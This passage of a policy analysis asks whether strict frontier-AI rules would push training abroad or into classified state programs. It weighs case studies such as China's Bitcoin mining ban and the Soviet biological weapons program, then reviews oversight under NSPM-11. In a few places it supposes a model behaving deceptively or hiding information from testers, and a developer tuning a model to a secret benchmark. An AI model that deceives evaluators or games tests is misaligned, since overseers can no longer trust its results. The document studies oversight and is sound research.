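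| Kind of Californian rule | Josephson's estimate that companies would follow it elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Safety duties for models trained on Californians' personal data | About 80% |
| Safety duties for models above a threshold of training computation | About 20% |
| Risk-based rules like those the EU had proposed | About 80% |

The estimates depend on five conditions: a large market, a regulator able to enforce the rule, political support for strictness, a regulatory target that companies cannot easily move, and a product that is expensive to make in two versions. Personal data meets the last two conditions well. Developers train on huge quantities of internet text, seldom know which of it Californians wrote, and cannot reliably remove it. A rule about that data would therefore apply to a model whether the company trained it in San Francisco or London. Making a second version would mean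 changing the data and repeating the most expensive stage of development.

Josephson thought a computation threshold would spread less easily because a company could save a copy of its model just before the threshold, sell that copy in California and continue training the version for everyone else. He also saw little public support for regulating large models. That second reason is weaker now that California and New York have both passed frontier laws that use computation thresholds. Many of the new duties, such as publishing a safety framework and protecting whistleblowers, also apply to the company as a whole, so a developer could not avoid them by selling a separate copy in California.

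These percentages are one author's judgments. Lancieri and colleagues are more skeptical about part of the conclusion and consider a Brussels effect from the EU's AI rules unlikely in the short to medium term, because companies can withhold models from Europe and other powers are pushing in the opposite direction. The disagreement matters less for displacement, because the rules give a company no reason to move its training whether it adopts European standards worldwide or keeps its model out of Europe.

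Threatening to withhold market access puts less pressure on a developer that doesn't need the market. A company could give up European customers if it earned enough elsewhere, or train a model abroad for a foreign government and never sell it to the public. A company that used a model only for its own research would also have less to lose. And if a law banned a training run but didn't restrict sales of the resulting model, a company could train the model abroad and still sell it at home.

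## What happened when other technologies were restricted

No government has banned a frontier training run, so the nearest evidence on how developers would react comes from other fields. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and the United States stopped funding some virus research in 2014. American nuclear weapons plants operated outside environmental law for decades, and the Soviet Union expanded a biological weapons program after signing a treaty against it. Good measurements of what moved exist only for the Bitcoin ban.

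### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners use specialized computers to compete at guessing a number. The winner adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and collects newly created coins. Miners measure their computing power in guesses per second, or hashrate. In March 2021, Inner Mongolia became the first Chinese province to ban mining on environmental grounds, and the national government followed in May. The ban covered all cryptocurrency mining in China, but it did not stop miners from exporting their machines.

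The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimates where Bitcoin mining takes place. Most miners join pools that combine their computing power and share the rewards, and four of these pools gave the centre location data based on their members' internet addresses. In March 2026, the data in the centre's *Bitcoin Mining Map* still ended in January 2022. The last column of the table therefore uses Philpot (2026), *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, from the mining services company Luxor.

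| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 (before the ban) | August 2021 (just after) | January 2022 (latest Cambridge figure) | Third quarter of 2026 (Luxor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | about 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

Luxor's estimates combine pool data with sales of mining machines and the software that runs on them, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Small differences from Cambridge's figures therefore mean little. In a later Cambridge survey, 75.4% of the activity covered was in the United States. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* warns that American companies' eagerness to respond probably inflated that number.

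Bitcoin mining was already leaving China before the ban. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, reported that China's share of mining fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8%. Part of the later American growth would probably have happened without the ban.

Bitcoin mining recovered within months of China's crackdown. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that world hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, about the share China had held just before the crackdown. According to *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022), hashrate reached its lowest point on 27 June, was almost back to its earlier level by 21 December, and set a new record in February 2022. But the recovery came from new machines as well as relocated ones, so total hashrate doesn't measure how much mining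 the ban displaced.

George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, came closer by studying electricity and trade. They compared electricity use before and after the ban in Chinese provinces that had hosted mines and provinces that had not, and did the same for American states. If electricity use changed only in the mining regions, the ban was the likely cause. Monthly consumption fell by about 1,170 gigawatt-hours, or 5%, in each of the four main Chinese mining provinces, and rose in the American mining states. Chinese exports of mining equipment to the United States also rose, and most of the American imports went to states with established mines, such as Texas and Georgia.

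George and colleagues estimate that relocation canceled 31–37% of the ban's effect. The ban still reduced total electricity use and fossil-fuel generation across China and the United States over the next two years. Their estimate covers only those two countries, so it leaves out miners who went to Kazakhstan or Russia, and worldwide leakage may have been higher.

Bitcoin mining also allows a rough estimate of the risk ratio, k, if carbon emissions stand in for risk. In *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*, de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022) calculated that the average unit of electricity used for mining produced 17% more carbon dioxide in August 2021 than in 2020. They attributed this to miners losing access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, and to some moving to Kazakhstan, where coal plants are less efficient. The 17% average includes miners who were never in China. If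 their emissions stayed the same, the increase for the miners who moved must have been larger.

That calculation assumes that the electricity a mine uses is as polluting as the local grid's average. George and colleagues looked instead at which power plants changed their output. When Chinese mines closed, fossil-fuel generation fell and hydropower did not, which suggests that the mines had been adding to coal use even in provinces with plenty of hydropower. Old coal plants then supplied much of the extra demand in the United States. On this evidence, the miners' original locations were dirtier than de Vries and colleagues assumed, and moving made less difference to emissions. Estimates of k can therefore differ widely even for an industry whose electricity use is metered.

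Not all the places that received the miners had weak oversight. Several American states passed laws favorable to mining, and Kentucky offered tax breaks, but the mines operated legally and in the open. Kazakhstan was more tolerant at first, but after power shortages in late 2021 it raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered mines. Its share of world hashrate has since fallen sharply. An AI developer that moves to a permissive country risks a similar change in policy.

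Venezuela's ban on cryptocurrency mining left the state's own mines running, a small parallel to the fear that strict AI rules would leave dangerous work in state hands. The government reaffirmed the total ban in May 2026, yet the country's estimated hashrate rose by about 20% that quarter. Philpot reports that the state runs most of the country's mines, using power the national grid cannot otherwise use, while it cracks down on private miners. The increase may reflect better use of existing machines, and nothing suggests that private miners moved into the state's operation.

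### How researchers found the hidden mines

China's reported hashrate was close to zero in July and August 2021. In September it jumped to 30.5 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second, 22% of the world total. The Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could have found or built so many secret sites in a month. They concluded that many miners had probably been working covertly for some time, using virtual private networks (VPNs) and other relays to make their machines appear to be abroad. As the miners grew more confident, they switched to relays inside China. A nearby relay is more profitable because a miner whose winning guess arrives late may lose the reward.

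Cambridge's figures support this explanation. Its country shares imply that world hashrate grew by only about 16 exahashes per second between August and September. Even if all that growth was in China, about 14 of the 30.5 exahashes must have appeared under other countries in August, unless an equal amount of mining elsewhere shut down at the same time. Ireland and Germany together accounted for about 9% of the world total in August, though Cambridge knew of no large mines in either country.

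Miners can hide their location, but shutting down their machines still lowers the total hashrate. De Vries and colleagues used this to check the pool data. According to that data, 44% of mining was in China before the crackdown, and total hashrate was 45% lower in early July than in May. Most Chinese miners therefore probably switched off, and many restarted within weeks behind foreign addresses.

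Covert miners survived by spreading small operations over many places and using off-grid electricity. Industry sources told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that brokers were shipping notable batches of machines to Xinjiang, in China's far west. Luxor put China's share of global Bitcoin mining at 14.1% in late 2025, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). Philpot attributes part of the decline since then to enforcement in Xinjiang. Five years after the ban, China still appears to host about an eighth of the world's Bitcoin mining, despite its government's extensive powers of surveillance.

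Frontier training would be harder to hide this way. Mining machines work almost independently, so an operator can put a few hundred in a warehouse and turn them off when power runs short. The chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, which favors putting them in a few big sites with steady power. An AI operator would also lose much more money in a raid. The investment firm CoinShares estimates that AI infrastructure costs about $8 million to $15 million per megawatt, compared with $0.7 million to $1 million for mining (reported in Frances, 2026, *Bitcoin News Today*).

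But researchers could detect the covert miners only because the miners had to connect to pools that recorded their addresses, and because every machine added to a public total of computing power. A secret training run would leave neither trace. The Chinese miners were also hiding from their own government, whereas a classified program's government would help it find electricity and keep visitors away.

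Miners can also put their hardware to a new use without moving it abroad. In September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched to a way of verifying transactions that uses about 99.95% less energy. Many of its miners then used their graphics chips to mine other currencies. George and colleagues estimate that this canceled about 30% of the energy savings. They argue that AI poses a similar problem, because its chips are versatile and companies can route computation between data centers. A rule that limited one kind of training might free chips for another kind that the rule did not cover.

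### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research, in its broad sense, gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped new federal funding for studies that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals through the air. The Department of Health and Human Services acknowledged in *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) that such studies can help countries prepare for outbreaks but also create safety and security risks.

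The pause was a condition of federal funding and did not make the experiments illegal. The White House also asked researchers already doing such work to stop until officials had assessed the risks, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The request applied regardless of who funded the work, as BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) noted, but it was voluntary. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service.

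The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, ended the pause in December 2017, when HHS introduced a special review for proposals of this kind. Francis Collins, then the NIH director, said the pause had initially halted 21 projects, 10 of which the agency later allowed to continue. That is too few projects to reveal much about how researchers generally respond to strict rules, even if the outcome of every one were known.

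There is little evidence that the pause moved work abroad or to other funders. Foreign governments and private foundations could still pay for the research, but no international register of these experiments exists, so nobody can compare the number abroad before and after 2014. Laboratories in the Netherlands and China had already published prominent experiments on bird flu by 2013, so similar papers from those countries after 2014 would not by themselves show that work had moved there.

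Critics often point to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which studied bat coronaviruses with NIH money received through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. NIH awarded that grant in 2014, before the pause began, so the pause can't have caused the original decision to fund work in Wuhan. In 2016 NIH questioned whether some of the proposed experiments fell under the pause and decided they did not. Scientists and politicians still dispute that judgment. If the critics are right, NIH applied its definition too narrowly, which would be a failure of oversight but not evidence that researchers moved work to escape a rule.

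Oversight varied among the places where the research could have moved. The Dutch government, for example, had required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export license before he published a bird flu study in 2012. A project that moved from Wisconsin to Rotterdam would have escaped the American funding rules but still faced government scrutiny.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 on biological research deals with foreign work much more directly. It tells agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspends federally funded research of this kind in the United States until a new policy is in place. Institutions that receive federal life-science grants must certify that they do not conduct, take part in or fund non-compliant research of this kind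 abroad. An institution that violates these terms can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The certification makes it harder for a university to accept American grants for its ordinary research while paying for prohibited experiments elsewhere. The order does not cover foreign laboratories without American funding. Frontier AI developers would be less vulnerable to a grant condition than universities are, because they depend mainly on investors and customers. But virology is easier to relocate in another way, since a small team needs a secure laboratory but not thousands of scarce chips.

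### The American nuclear weapons complex

The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, ran the U.S. nuclear weapons plants and also set their safety and environmental rules. The Department of Energy inherited both roles in 1977. For most of the Cold War, outside regulators could do little about the waste from these plants, and secrecy kept people living nearby from learning much about it.

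Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a general law on hazardous waste, in 1976. The Department of Energy maintained that its weapons plants were exempt because the law did not apply where it was inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. One of those plants, Y-12 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had used huge quantities of mercury to make material for hydrogen bombs. In 1983 the department disclosed that the plant had lost or could not account for about two million pounds of the mercury.

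The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), a federal court in Tennessee held that the hazardous waste law applied to Y-12. The Atomic Energy Act still governed nuclear materials, but the department could not use it to exempt ordinary toxic chemicals from the waste law. The ruling meant that a weapons plant could be subject to civilian environmental rules without civilian regulators taking control of the weapons.

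Enforcement took longer. In 1992 the Supreme Court held in a case from Ohio that states could not fine the department for past violations, because Congress had not clearly waived federal immunity. Congress responded that year, sixteen years after the original law, with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states impose such fines under the hazardous waste law. The act also strengthened the Environmental Protection Agency's power to issue orders to other federal agencies, and required the department to list its mixed radioactive and chemical waste and plan how to treat it.

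Even after Congress made federal facilities more accountable, some secret sites kept more protection from disclosure than others. In the 1990s, former workers at an Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over the alleged burning of toxic waste in open pits. President Clinton used a clause in the hazardous waste law to exempt the base from any requirement to disclose classified information, and the workers could not get the records they wanted.

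In the early 2020s, the Department of Energy officially estimated its environmental liability at a little over $500 billion, most of it for cleaning up after the Cold War weapons program. The estimate shows how large a problem an agency can build up when it has production targets to meet and polices itself. It does not measure the harm that self-regulation caused, because commercial chemical plants of the same period also polluted heavily, some contamination would have occurred under any rules, and the estimate has grown partly because officials have learned more about the sites.

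The government controlled nuclear weapons production from the beginning, so no civilian rule displaced it into the state. The weapons complex is therefore useful mainly as evidence about k, the danger of work at a destination with weak outside oversight. Even for k the comparison is limited, because problems in AI work may be harder to correct afterward. Mercury from weapons production stays in soil and streams, where inspectors can measure it decades later, but a classified AI project that narrowly avoided an accident might leave no evidence outside its own files.

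### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It did not set up an inspectorate. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government secretly violated the treaty, although it had signed it and helped administer it as one of three countries that kept its official documents.

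The Soviet program began in the 1920s but grew much larger after 1972. In the early 1970s the leadership created Biopreparat, which appeared to do civilian biotechnology while much of its work served the military. At its height the whole program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Foreign governments learned much of what they know about Biopreparat from scientists who left, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989.

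It is uncertain whether the treaty caused any of the growth. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how scientists such as Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that the country was falling behind in molecular biology and that the new techniques had military uses. That motive did not depend on a ban. Many Soviet officials also believed that the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, was secretly continuing its program. They could have believed this, and had the same reason to expand, without a treaty.

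A treaty that rivals obey can also make cheating more valuable, because the cheater gains a weapon that nobody else has. No known document shows that Soviet leaders expanded the program for this reason. Without the treaty, they might have spent just as much, and the United States might have restarted its own program. The treaty more clearly affected how the program was organized. Once the weapons were illegal, the state had a strong reason to put the work in supposedly civilian institutes, where foreign governments were less likely to recognize it.

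The Soviet Union hid a military program among civilian laboratories, which is nearly the reverse of the displacement claim. Similar concealment is possible with AI, because a data center that trains military models would be hard to hide but can look much like one that serves ordinary customers.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Did the rule move work? | Oversight where the work continued | Quality of the evidence |
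|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Yes, abroad and underground | Legal and open in the United States; evasive in China | Good, from electricity, trade and pool data |
| Gain-of-function research | Unclear | Varied by country and funder | Poor, with few projects and no register |
| Nuclear weapons complex | No, the state already controlled it | Mostly internal until the 1980s | Good on oversight, irrelevant to movement |
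| Soviet biological weapons | Probably changed its cover; effect on size unclear | Secret and internal | Partial, mostly from defectors and later disclosures |

Bitcoin mining is the only case that clearly shows displacement. China's strict rule still achieved much of its aim, since about two-thirds of the measured reduction remained despite the displacement. Miners could move quickly because their machines were portable, other countries allowed mining, and the Chinese government let the equipment leave. An American AI developer might not be allowed to move its equipment abroad.

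The nuclear and Soviet programs show how badly oversight can fail when a state runs dangerous work in secret and answers only to itself. They are reason to fear that k would be high for a classified AI program, but they give no estimate of d, the share of work that a civilian rule would move into such a program. The research pause gives no clear evidence about either k or d. Some work may have moved, but too few projects were involved, and too little information about them is public, to tell.

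None of the four cases supports both parts of the displacement claim, that restricted work moves elsewhere and that it becomes more dangerous there. Much of the Bitcoin mining that left China went to the United States, where researchers could observe it, and the programs with the worst oversight were under state control before the rules existed. Four well-known cases are not a representative sample, but citing the Bitcoin ban to show that AI work would move, and the Soviet program to show how dangerous it would become, combines evidence from two very different situations.

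## Oversight of AI inside national-security programs

The displacement claim depends on oversight being weaker where the work goes. In a classified AI program in the United States, only some checks are weaker. The table compares such a program with a large American commercial developer in late 2026.

| Check | Commercial developer | Classified program |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Must publish a safety framework under California law | Details secret by law; some unclassified policies also unreleased |
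| Outside testing | Mostly voluntary; Illinois will require audits from 2027 | Testers work for the government, often for the same department |
| Incident reporting | Critical safety incidents to California within 15 days | Up the chain of command |
| Whistleblowing | California law protects reports to state and federal authorities | Inspectors general and certain congressional committees; telling the press can be a crime |
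| Courts | Customers, rivals and states can sue and obtain records | Secrecy often prevents a case from starting or keeps evidence out |
| Legislators | Public hearings and subpoenas | Secret briefings and control of the budget |
| Inspectors general | None | Access to secret files, with exceptions |
| Security against theft | Varies; weak against the best foreign spies | Isolated networks and vetted staff, but a history of large leaks |

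The classified program does better on inspectors general and security, and worst on public disclosure, whistleblowing and the courts, which all depend on someone outside the government finding out what happened.

The Pentagon also keeps some unclassified material from the public. In April 2026 it revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, adding a chapter that envisions AI starting actions while humans monitor it. The document is unclassified, but the public learned of the changes only because Bloomberg obtained a copy, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The latest public edition dates from 2018. The Pentagon is unlikely to announce a secret training run if it does not publish an unclassified policy on targeting.

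An engineer at a commercial developer who thinks a new model is dangerous can tell California's attorney general, or talk to a newspaper and risk a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. On a classified program, the same engineer could report the danger to an inspector general or, through a set procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees, but could be imprisoned for talking to a newspaper. The permitted routes can work only if the few people who receive these reports understand frontier AI well enough to see the problem.

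Secrecy can block a lawsuit before a judge considers the merits. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their own communications, partly because the program was secret. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. Judges still have some power, and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute put details of classified deployments on the public record. But the plaintiff in that case was a rich company that knew exactly what the government had done to it.

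Congress has more direct power over a state program than over a private company because it can refuse to fund the program. The current defense authorization act requires a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI to report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the next defense bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

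An executive order of 20 November 2026 could make such questions harder to answer. Federal contractors must now tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch, and must withhold communications that officials consider privileged. The order also covers subcontractors, according to a summary that accompanies Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). If a developer moved its training run into a defense contract, the order would cover that run.

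Inspectors general are the one check that commercial developers lack entirely. They investigate their own departments and can read classified files, but their independence is limited. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. The defense secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining certain sensitive matters, but must notify Congress.

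### What NSPM-11 permits and requires

The main American rules for military and intelligence AI come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It replaced NSM-25, the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the new memorandum as a way to speed up adoption while ensuring responsible use.

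Under Section 2(b), agencies are supposed to adapt commercial or open-source AI systems first, but may develop their own where a commercial product is unsuitable "due to security or mission limitations". Those reasons don't include a civilian ban on large models, though if no company could legally build the model an agency wanted, the agency could argue that the lack of a product limited its mission. The unclassified text doesn't cap the size of internal training runs or require outside approval for them. The memorandum also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities, which would depend on funding from Congress.

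Section 2(d) makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. This makes it easier for investigators to assign blame than if responsibility were spread across committees. But the responsible officials also want the mission to succeed, which gives them a conflict of interest. The nuclear weapons complex had the same conflict, because one agency both set production targets and policed its own waste.

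The testing rules leave much of the work to the agencies that use the systems. Under section 5(f), the Pentagon, working through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence must write standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. Two White House officials review the methods, which are published only "where appropriate". Section 6 defines "AI incident response" to include detecting, analyzing and recovering from malfunctions, but no other unclassified provision uses the term. The classified annex may contain rules on incidents, but outsiders cannot assess them.

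The 2024 White House memorandum also had a classified annex, but the amount of public detail on permitted and forbidden uses has changed since then.

Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to disable or materially modify, without official knowledge and approval, a system that the government depends on. An agency can grant an exception of up to a year and must report it to two presidential aides, but not to Congress.

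This termination rule weakens the developer as a possible check on a classified program. If a company trains a model under a secret contract and later discovers that the model behaves deceptively, the company can warn its customer but cannot switch the model off without permission. The rule has a reasonable military justification, because a supplier that suddenly shut off a model could endanger soldiers in the middle of an operation. That justification is weaker for an experimental model that no soldier relies on yet, but the clause may not apply to a model still in training, because it covers only systems that personnel depend on for their missions.

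### Which documents have appeared

NSPM-11 set deadlines of 90 or 120 days for most of the policies that would put it into practice. The table lists the policies that matter most for oversight.

| Document | Due | Provision for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | 3 September 2026 | None stated; earlier versions are public |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | 3 September 2026 | None stated |
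| Classified annex | 3 September 2026 | Secret |
| Joint strategy for managing AI risk | 3 October 2026 | After White House review |
| Standard testing methods | 3 October 2026 | After White House review, where appropriate |

The Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons was still pending when Tan (2026) discussed it on 24 July in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and there is no public report of its release since. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it lacks specific testing protocols for AI. Even a strict revision would mainly affect weapons and might not affect whether an agency can train a frontier model.

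The policy on national security systems, the government networks for military and intelligence work, matters more for displacement. It is supposed to resemble the rules for ordinary agencies "to the extent appropriate", and those rules include minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. A strict policy would narrow the gap in safeguards between civilian and classified work. The memorandum does not require publication, so if no policy appears by the deadline, officials may have missed it or may have finished on time without publishing the result.

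### Three readings of the memorandum

EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects that NSPM-11 replaced concrete protections with general promises. A framework published with the 2024 memorandum banned some uses of AI, singled out others for extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also notes that the new text refers to the privacy of American citizens, although constitutional protections extend to many noncitizens. EPIC is right about the memorandum itself. The policy due in September could restore some of the lost protections, but it is not required to.

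Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, thinks human responsibility within the chain of command is the right approach to military AI, and notes that the Biden administration also took it. But he doubts the people in charge because, in his view, the White House has behaved as if executive power had no limits, and a system of human accountability works only if officials respect the institutions that check them.

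Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official who doubts that the government can build its own frontier models, is more favorable to NSPM-11. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in paired commentaries that the previous administration had a civilian standards body test frontier models voluntarily, while NSPM-11 moves testing into the national-security agencies and makes reliability a contract term. Nguyen thinks this could produce systems that agencies test before deployment, monitor in use and cut off when they fail. But he says the memorandum leaves open who decides what use is lawful: the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress. He wants Congress to write the limits into law and fund independent evaluation.

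Horowitz and Nguyen disagree less than their tones suggest. Both think the memorandum could support good oversight, and both want Congress involved. But a president can rewrite the memorandum without a vote, so if frontier development moves into national-security programs, the protections they value would be easier to undo than a civilian statute such as SB 53.

### Secret review of commercial models

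Commercial development is also becoming less visible to the public. Under Executive Order 14409, which established the voluntary 30-day testing period in June 2026, officials use a classified benchmark to judge which models are capable enough to be covered.

There are good reasons to keep such a benchmark secret. Test questions about cyberattacks could help attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the benchmark measures the right abilities or whether officials apply it consistently. The June directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same problem, since the government relied on its own evaluation and published little of it.

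Secret review can still reduce risk, since government testers may know about foreign hacking methods that no private evaluator has seen. However, when the review of commercial models and the oversight of state programs are both secret, the public loses less information if development moves from companies into a state program than it would have a few years ago.

The intelligence community now also has a leading role in designing the rules. On 4 October, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Its report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times'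 *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Clayton has described the government as a "cop on the beat" and said that developers are responsible when their products hack a website. The task force is considering whether to make incident reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. If Congress or an agency required these reports, officials would learn more about commercial work, but the public might not. The reported questions concern AI companies, not models that agencies build for themselves.

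The force's leaders have other interests in the outcome. Clayton oversees agencies that buy and use AI, and one of his three vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Their experience could be useful, but a regulator who is also a customer may be lenient with a supplier or use safety rules to gain bargaining power. The Hindustan Times reports that the findings will go to the president and his chief of staff, and that Representative Lori Trahan criticized the force for lacking authorization from Congress.

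### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former legal adviser at the National Security Council, explains why AI and secrecy are a difficult combination. She describes one black box inside another. The inner box is the AI system, whose outputs even its builders often cannot explain. The outer box is the secrecy around national-security work, which keeps most people from seeing how officials use the system.

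Government secrecy and the opacity of AI models each make the other harder to overcome. Suppose an intelligence agency's model flags a man as a likely courier for a terrorist group, and he is then unable to board a plane. An inspector with the right clearance asks the analyst for the reasons. In an older case the analyst could point to an informant or an intercepted call, but here the analyst may know only that the model gave the man a high score. Outside specialists could examine the model for errors, but they have no clearance. The man cannot supply facts that would clear him, because he does not know that a model was involved.

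Deeks writes mainly about how governments use AI, but the argument also applies to frontier development. A commercial developer that finds its model hiding information from testers can publish the result, and other laboratories can then look for the same behavior in their own models. A classified program might discover the problem first and keep it secret, and it would have fewer people available to find the cause.

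The argument describes national-security AI programs better than it distinguishes them from commercial ones. Commercial developers also can't fully explain their models and keep much of their work secret. The outer box of government secrecy has openings that a company's does not, because inspectors general and congressional committees have legal rights of access. The case for a high risk ratio therefore depends on whether overseers with clearance have enough expertise, time and independence to replace outside scrutiny.

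A recent staffing cut at the Pentagon is not encouraging for oversight of military AI. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check weapons independently of the services that buy them, and its job includes testing weapons that use AI. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to about 45, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Even at full strength, the office concentrated on major weapons programs and might never have seen an experimental model inside an intelligence agency.

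A separate office, the Responsible AI Division, helps Pentagon teams apply the department's principles for safe AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined that effort in *Artificial Intelligence*. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. As of April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI, and a council meant to solve shared problems had not met between late 2024 and August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

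The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage.

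The congressional audit's survey covered ten projects, fewer than 3% of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February, and relied on officials' own answers. None of the survey's findings concerns frontier training. But the audit is evidence that the Pentagon has too few people for the internal oversight it has promised, and it would need more to oversee a frontier training run moved into a military program. The audit is also evidence that outside scrutiny of the military sometimes works. The auditors got answers and published them, and the Pentagon accepted their recommendations, though it had not carried them out by 22 October.

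### The case for state programs

Security against theft is the best reason to think that frontier work might be safer in a classified program. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that companies could not yet protect their weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services and would need government help. A classified program already has guarded buildings, vetted staff and networks cut off from the internet.

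Intelligence agencies have lost some of their most dangerous software despite their secrecy. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools taken from the NSA. Criminals and governments soon used them, most famously in WannaCry, an attack that disabled computers in some 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In 2017 WikiLeaks published hacking tools that a CIA employee had stolen. A CIA task force found that security in the unit responsible had been lax, and that the agency might never have noticed the theft if the employee had given the tools to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks. The theft of an AI model from a secret program could be just as hard to detect.

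Companies can also get some of the government's protection without moving their work into a classified program. Under NSPM-11, agencies are to offer willing developers threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, and help with vetting staff and securing data centers. The more of this help companies accept, the less security they would gain by moving.

A state program also has less reason to release a model. It does not need subscribers or a new product before its next funding round, so it could keep a dangerous model on one isolated network for years. This is a large benefit if the main danger is that criminals will use a public model to build weapons.

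A program that never sells its model can still face pressure to use it. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth said that for the foreseeable future the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a system does what people intend. NSPM-11 likewise directs agencies to make frontier models available to their staff "without delay". A general who believes a rival is ahead may be as impatient to deploy a model as an investor. A military system could also control weapons, so a mistake might kill people before any public release.

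The last argument for state programs is that elected officials have a democratic legitimacy that company directors lack. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a program's money, but the public has no vote on who runs OpenAI. This argument is weaker when the program is secret, because voters can't punish a failure they never hear about. Members of the intelligence committees can hear about it, but they often cannot tell their constituents or consult outside experts.

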